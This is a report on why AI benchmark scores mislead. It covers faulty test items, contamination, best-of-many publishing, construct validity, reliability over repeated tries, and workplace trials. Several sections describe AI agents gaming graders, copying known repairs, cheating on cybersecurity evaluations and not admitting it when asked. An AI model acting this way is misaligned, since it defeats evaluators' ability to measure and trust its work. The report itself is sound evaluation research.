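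Stanford HAI cites this work for an "error rate" of 42% on GSM8K, but 42 seems to be the number of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, not a percentage of the whole test. Estimates for the whole test depend on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of questions faulty, counting ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When they checked the first 100 questions and also counted grading errors, they found about 30% faulty.

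Nearly all of those 30 or so faults were grading errors that lowered scores. On one question, the grader rejected "$7.00" when the right answer was $7. Such faults can greatly affect rankings once the best models make few real mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score in one comparison on GSM8K, but came second after researchers removed the invalid questions.

Other faults raise scores. In the MMLU subjects that Truong and colleagues checked, many models favour "All of the above" when it is an option. It is usually correct, so they do unusually well on some of the harder questions. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) to test whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Some models wrote about an actual bird and scored higher than models that had understood the request.

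### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI found that the grader in the original SWE-bench could mark valid solutions as incorrect. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's audit in February 2026 produced a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share of faulty tasks could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

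Most of the faults should have made scores too low. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One test required a function to have a particular name, so an agent that fixed the bug but used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the instructions left out.

But a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that a good engineer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had introduced this setting in about version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check for it. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%, so scores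 well above that would be suspicious.

OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development and increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI showed that the benchmark has serious faults and that models have seen parts of it, but not how much of the recent improvement came from contamination. Measuring that would require comparing these scores with scores on new, equally difficult tasks.

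OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

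Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because the tests barely checked the requested feature. The agents found this in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers considered it the main fault in 9.4%. That leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark with faults that should make a task harder. If those tasks were all impossible, the highest score a model could get without help would be about 76%, below what the best models got. Some are probably solvable with a lucky guess, so this doesn't prove that the models had help, but it is a reason to doubt a score of 80%. Even a correct pass is limited evidence of useful work. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

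### Agents that find a way around the task

A model that only answers questions can use a leaked answer only if it remembers it, but an agent with tools may be able to find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, calls this "solution contamination". It uses "grader gaming" for cases where an agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without really doing the task. For example, an agent might write a program that gives the right output only for the test cases.

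Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect of answers that agents can find during a test. Jain works at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools and its own model, Composer. The study ran models on two benchmarks in the usual way, then removed each project's later history and blocked nearly all internet access. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

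| Model | Usual set-up | Answers sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads the older Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the usual set-up, but by only 6 when access to the answers is blocked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the block lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that affected its own model, Composer 2.5, most. The gaps may still overstate the effect of copying, because the block could also have kept agents from looking up ordinary documentation.

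Jain also reports that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro involved retrieving the known repair. These successes covered about 55% of the benchmark's tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points when the answers were unavailable. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of these tasks without the answer. Looking up an existing repair is also sensible in real work, but most bugs a programmer needs to fix do not yet have a published repair, so a score that depends on finding one overstates how often the model would fix them.

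SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the benchmark's files, but an agent can still find a repair on the web. Other tests have similar problems. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, by breaking the rules or going outside the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked what they had done, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

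An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and the tester misses it. AISI's staff read the records behind its published results, and as far as they know no cheating has inflated them. This takes time, and it does not always save the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

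| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. That removes the inflation but may make the result too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

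### Training for the test and choosing what to publish

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on many questions similar to those in the test, even if they use none of the test questions themselves. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what people take it to mean. A model trained on thousands of bar exam questions may really be good at answering such questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions are more alike than either is to a lawyer's real work, so having any exam questions in the training data could make a model look more useful than it is. Training too narrowly on questions in GSM8K's style may also explain some of the drops in scores on GSM1k.

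Rankings based on people's preferences have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site turns these votes into ratings like those in chess. Users keep bringing new prompts, so there is no fixed answer key to memorise. But according to Landgrebe and Smith, Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

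This raises ratings even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating includes some luck. Suppose that the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of several equally good versions will be overrated by this much:

| Versions tested | Average overrating of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
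| 20 | 19 points |

According to Stanford HAI, the top four companies on Arena were only 22 points apart in March 2026. Arena uses a chess-style rating, so that gap means users would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time. A 15-point bonus could easily change the order. If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. Collecting new votes on that version would remove any bonus that came from luck.

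Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed users closed models more often than openly available ones and removed fewer of them. The companies that make closed models therefore received much more data about what Arena's users ask and prefer. Training on such data improves results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

A published score can also come from a different version of a model than the one people get. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to rank higher, and of possibly training on test questions. Meta disputed this. Developers can get a smaller advantage on almost any benchmark by repeating it, because scores vary from run to run. A company that publishes the best of five runs will usually report a higher score than one that publishes the average, even if their models are equally good.

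## Why an accurate score may not predict performance in use

If a benchmark has no leaked questions or errors in its answer key, and the tester gave the model enough tools and time, the score accurately records how often the model passed those tasks. Someone who wants the model for other work still has to infer how well it will do there, and that inference can be wrong.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They cannot directly observe a trait like anxiety or an ability like reasoning, so they infer it from how people answer questions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct and explained how to find out whether a test measures it.

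Some tests don't need a construct. An employer can check whether scores on a block-moving test predict later job performance, even if the employer has no interest in block-moving itself. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the 1,000 words on a list can test them on a random sample of those words. Construct validity matters when there is no agreed outcome to predict and no agreed list to sample from, which is usually the case when someone claims that a benchmark measures "reasoning".

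Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. To decide, a psychologist works out what else each explanation predicts. Anxious students should seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks, and in the example the scores correlate with both. If the test measured ambition, the scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they aren't. Confidence in the test grows as more predictions come true, especially if they concern very different kinds of behaviour.

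Validity is a matter of degree, and a psychologist can sometimes put rough limits on it. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If they also correlate at 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that requires creativity, then creativity probably accounts for at least 36% (0.60²) of that variation. Creativity's share would therefore be between 36% and 84%.

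In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests of people are. AI researchers who use a human test may therefore have less evidence of its validity than they think.

### What a human exam leaves out

An exam score supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also count the pages of a contract, remember what a client said an hour ago and notice a missing attachment, so the exam doesn't need to test these skills. A model learned in a very different way and may pass without them.

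Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express this point in the mathematics of test design. In a standard model, the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly answers to it reflect the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Test designers estimate these values from the answers of a particular group of people. To compare another group with them, the designers need measurement invariance: anyone with the same ξ must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is different for language models, a model and a person can get the same score without having the same amount of the trait.

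A model can contradict itself on a personality test and still get an ordinary score. These tests often contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the scorer reverses the score for the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement gets a 4 for being talkative and, after the reversal, a 2 for being quiet, which average to 3. On one widely used test, average human scores for the different traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's.

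Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether, which seems too strict. A law firm could check whether models with higher bar exam scores draft better contracts, and use the scores if they do, just as the employer uses the test with blocks. But the firm would have to collect this evidence about models, because evidence about people does not apply to them.

People tend to judge models as they would judge other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed participants how an unnamed model had answered one question and recorded whether this changed their expectations about another. They collected 18,972 such judgements and used them to predict which questions people would trust each model with. When mistakes carried a high penalty, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse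 than less capable ones on the questions people would trust them with, because seeing a good answer had made people overconfident.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The user soon learns to trust the first model only with arithmetic, where it gets everything right. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the user trusts it with all three kinds, and it gets a third of the questions wrong. Yet the second model would score higher than the first on any fixed test that included multivariable calculus.

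### How designers justify their benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark designers show that their tests are valid. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness".

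GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, does fairly well by these standards. Its designers explained what it covers and wrote new problems for it. But a model needs to read carefully, reason and do arithmetic to solve them, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of these it got wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence of general logical reasoning.

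The review shows that someone who reads a reasoning score of 85% usually can't look up good evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. These figures don't mean that half of all benchmarks are bad, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never showed that it was. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ended before most of today's agent benchmarks appeared.

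### Which tasks become benchmark tasks

Cronbach and Meehl advised anyone building a test that samples from a larger body of tasks to define that body and then sample from it systematically. This is hard for software engineering or office work because nobody has a complete list of the tasks. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17% used random sampling. Another 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and 27% relied partly on such data.

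Designers also need tasks they can run cheaply on many models. The most convenient tasks are short, include all the necessary information and have an answer that a program can check. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81% marked at least some answers by exact match with an answer key. Only 13% used human ratings.

Much ordinary work is less clearly specified than a benchmark task. A manager who asks for a short report on why sales fell in March has not said which figures to use, whom to ask about the strange ones or how much detail to include. To turn this request into a benchmark task, a designer would supply the right spreadsheet, ask a precise question and check one number in the answer. A model could get that number right every time and still be poor at finding out what the manager wants.

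Suppose 60% of a job consists of tasks like those on a benchmark, where the model succeeds 95% of the time, and it succeeds at half of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. If a new version scores 99% on the benchmark but is no better at the other tasks, the overall rate rises only to about 79%. Improvement may well be uneven in this way, since checkable tasks are the easiest to train on.

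The choice of tasks can also make a score too low. Contest mathematics is much harder than most of the mathematics people need at work, so a model that fails at it may still be good at checking invoices. But even a hard contest can leave out something simple. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, an American school contest, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it is therefore a poor guide to how well a model calculates with large numbers.

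### Three failures in deployment

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but poorly in use, and identify three recurring failures. One, which they call "proxy displacement", happens when people treat an easily computed measure as if it were the thing they care about. For example, in a study they cite, about 40% of the solutions from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had security vulnerabilities, which the tests in a coding benchmark may not look for.

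"Temporal collapse" means mistaking performance at one moment for a lasting improvement. A student may finish more exercises with a chatbot's help and learn less from them. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what happens to the user's own ability:

U = C(after) − C(before).

Comparing the student's work with C(before) can reveal learning or lost skill if C(before) is what the student could do before ever using the chatbot. If it is instead what the student could do today without help, the comparison measures only how useful the chatbot is in the moment. A failure to learn matters less to a company that just needs a letter translated.

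The third failure, "distributional concealment", is that a good average can hide bad results for some users. If a system is right 98% of the time for nine users in ten and 68% of the time for the tenth, its average is still 95%.

Mondal and Bhardwaj did not draw a random sample of deployments, so their cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. Some cases involve older kinds of AI, such as a hospital system for predicting sepsis, and are weaker evidence about language models. The problem with averages, however, is a matter of arithmetic and affects any kind of system.

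### What an average hides

An average score depends on how many questions of each kind happen to be in the test. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose that one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and another gets 80% and 90%. The first model scores higher over all the questions in both subjects, 84% to 81%, but would score lower, 70% to 85%, if the two subjects counted equally.

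Averages also hide how consistent a system is. Imagine two systems that each score 90%. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. The steady one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If people give each system the same task several times, the results soon diverge:

| Tries at each task | Erratic system: every try succeeds | Steady system: every try succeeds | Erratic system: at least one try succeeds | Steady system: at least one try succeeds |
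|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |

Two systems can both average 90% on a benchmark but differ in how consistently they pass each task. If a system has an independent 90% chance of passing any task on each attempt, it passes all eight repeats of a task only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A system that passes the same 90% of tasks on every attempt passes all eight repeats on 90% of tasks.

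Which system is more useful depends on the job. A programmer who can test each attempt would prefer the erratic system. A company that handles the same few requests thousands of times would prefer the steady one, since it can find out which requests fail and give those to a person. If nobody identifies those requests, anyone who makes them will get a wrong answer every time. A tester who ran each task once could not tell the two systems apart.

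### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that measures consistency directly. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people and come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

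Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on single tries, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. To get a result for a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the figures for its four questions, so the model has to be right 16 times out of 16. These are some of the results:

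| Model | One try | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models get 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but average 86% when they have to be right every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model fails on all six runs and half from questions that it sometimes gets right. Individual models differ a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra is much like the steady system, getting 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, gets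 83.6% right at least once and 52.6% right all four times.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its 16-out-of-16 result rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

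The errors were also hard to anticipate. When one of the better models failed a question in a family, it usually got the other three right on every run. But different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. So a company can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

The benchmark also provides some evidence that skills that go together in people don't always go together in models. Kelly and colleagues tested 315 candidate questions on people before choosing the final set. People did best on visual questions, answering 84% correctly, and worst on mathematical ones, answering 76% correctly. On the final set, the models answered 83% of the visual questions and 98% of the mathematical ones correctly. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy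 was −0.64. Because the two sets of questions were different, only the order of the categories is comparable, but the models' order is roughly the reverse of what experience with people would suggest.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so their test is harder for models than ordinary easy questions, and the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. Nor does it show that models are less reliable than people. People got 91% of the original questions in the final set right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them to be right 16 times in a row, but if their errors were independent, they would manage that only about 21% of the time.

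### Correlations between benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that models that score well on one imperfect test also tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They considered this tentative evidence of a general ability, similar to general intelligence in people. If they are right, someone choosing between models can learn a lot from almost any decent benchmark, and even more from an average of several.

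Humanity's First Exam partly supports this reply. The 18 models rank in almost the same order by single tries as by 16 successes out of 16, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. But the ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries have to succeed. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. If a job allows one mistake in a thousand, a model that makes one in fifty is unsuitable even if it ranks first.

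It is also unclear what different benchmarks measure in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that much of what looks like general ability reflects model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for size.

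Psychologists usually analyse such correlations with a latent factor model,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of scores, f is a smaller list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is error. With this model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the abilities explained. Kearns then made the abilities themselves depend on the number of parameters, n:

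f = w log n + u,

where w is the effect of size on each ability and u is whatever size does not explain. The new version also let scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main ones that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The factor that rises earliest with size is strongest on simple counting and parsing, and the one that rises latest is strongest on tasks with many steps.

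Kearns concluded that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but the evidence is mixed. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to have mattered more than size. Size also explained less than half the variation in the original dominant factor.

Kearns next tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the best models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new method beat its main rival on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average error, 1.16 against 1.47. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Quantifying construct validity this way is promising, but it has not yet clearly improved predictions even of other test scores.

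High correlations between benchmarks meant to measure different things can also be a bad sign. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less with each other than two reasoning benchmarks do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well with each other as rankings within either group. This may be because all of them mostly reflect general ability, which the analysis did not separate out. A high "reasoning" score is therefore little evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular.

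Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between model rankings better than a shared subject did. They also looked at BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

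All of these are correlations between tests. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that need human marking or more than one exchange with the user, and Kearns used only multiple-choice questions. Even if models ranked in the same order on every such benchmark, the rankings would not show how well they work with a client who keeps changing the instructions.

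## What studies of AI at real work have found

The most direct way to find out whether a model is useful at work is to give it to some workers but not others and compare the results. One of the first large experiments of this kind, run in the months after GPT-4's release, tested whether the model could do professional work, as many people had concluded from its exam scores.

### Management consultants with GPT-4

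Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in prompting.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, from thinking up ideas to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and wrote answers that graders rated about 40% better. The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI got this right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4, and training in prompting did not help.

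Both assignments look like ordinary consulting, and a consultant could not tell from GPT-4's bar exam percentile which one to give it. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the second assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, by hiding the crucial details in the interview notes. The results therefore show that people will accept a model's wrong answer and make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

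### Experienced programmers with and without AI

By early 2025, the best models could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and many people assumed they were saving programmers a lot of time. METR tested this with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

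The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. They had spent time writing prompts, waiting, and checking or discarding suggestions, fewer than half of which they accepted. SWE-bench scores don't account for this time. However, the sample was very small, and it was unusual because the developers had years of experience in their projects and so had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

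METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

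Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither interval rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

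Leaving out a few tasks of that kind can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI reduces nine of them to 9.5 hours and the tenth to one hour, so it saves 13.5% of the total time. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse. The time records were also less reliable than before. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, and some never finished the tasks they had to do by hand. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this trial design as no longer reliable.

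*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of about 6%, with savings of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people raised the overall estimate to 20%, but under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large saving. METR considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the effect. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that they found it valuable, but the first group had also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

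### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

In an open-source project, even after code passes its tests, a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. They also reviewed repairs written by people, because maintainers sometimes reject good human work. If they accepted 80% of the human repairs and 40% of the AI ones, for example, a fairer rate for the AI would be 50%. METR's finding of about half already includes such an adjustment.

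On average, the share of AI repairs that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Some of the rejected code was badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem. There was also weaker evidence that the share maintainers would merge was rising more slowly than the benchmark scores.

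A company using an agent that scores 60% should therefore expect to merge perhaps 30% of the agent's repairs as they stand, not 60%. Human programmers usually get comments from a reviewer and try again, but METR's agents could not, so METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on their ability. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

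### Medical decisions by the public

Unlike the experts in these programming studies, most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom can't recognise a bad answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a trial led by Andrew Bean of Oxford, tested whether models that do well on medical exams help such people make better decisions.

The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

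| Who made the decision | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. The conversations show that this was partly because participants often left out important symptoms, and partly because the models often mentioned the right condition along with wrong ones, leaving participants to choose between them. Medical exam questions contain all the relevant facts and don't require anyone to act on the answer, so exam scores don't measure either problem.

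The researchers also had a language model play the patient, which is an easy way to test a chatbot in conversation. The simulated patients did much better than the real people, so testing only with them would have hidden most of the failure. The trial's weakness is that its participants were acting out a scenario. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a written description contains, and has a much stronger reason to ask another question. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, though a higher exam score would not show this.

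### Professional tasks and paid remote work

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers tried to make benchmarks more like paid work, and got very different results. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

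The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos and video games, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

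Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between the two results. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do easily, while many of the freelance projects require specialised software and the ability to judge how the result looks or sounds. The freelance projects are also about four times as long as the GDPval tasks.

The studies also set different standards for success. An agent's report can beat an expert's in a direct comparison and still need corrections before it could go to a client. On the Remote Labor Index, one unusable file could be enough to fail a whole project.

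Real projects usually require talking with a client, which neither test includes. GDPval gives the model full instructions and one chance to answer, and the Remote Labor Index left out projects that depended on contact with the client. Both results are also about a year old. They are better evidence of how much the choice of work affects a score than of what agents can do now.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

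The most detailed recent workplace data come from OpenAI, which measured how its own researchers use coding agents. It published the results in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The data cover jobs that the researchers gave to agents because they wanted the work done, not tasks chosen by an experimenter.

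EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for work that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

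These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because the average can rise when researchers change what they delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were this kind of coding, the average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the average would be about 66%, even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may have affected its figures. Such changes could also lower the average, since people tend to delegate harder work as they come to trust an agent.

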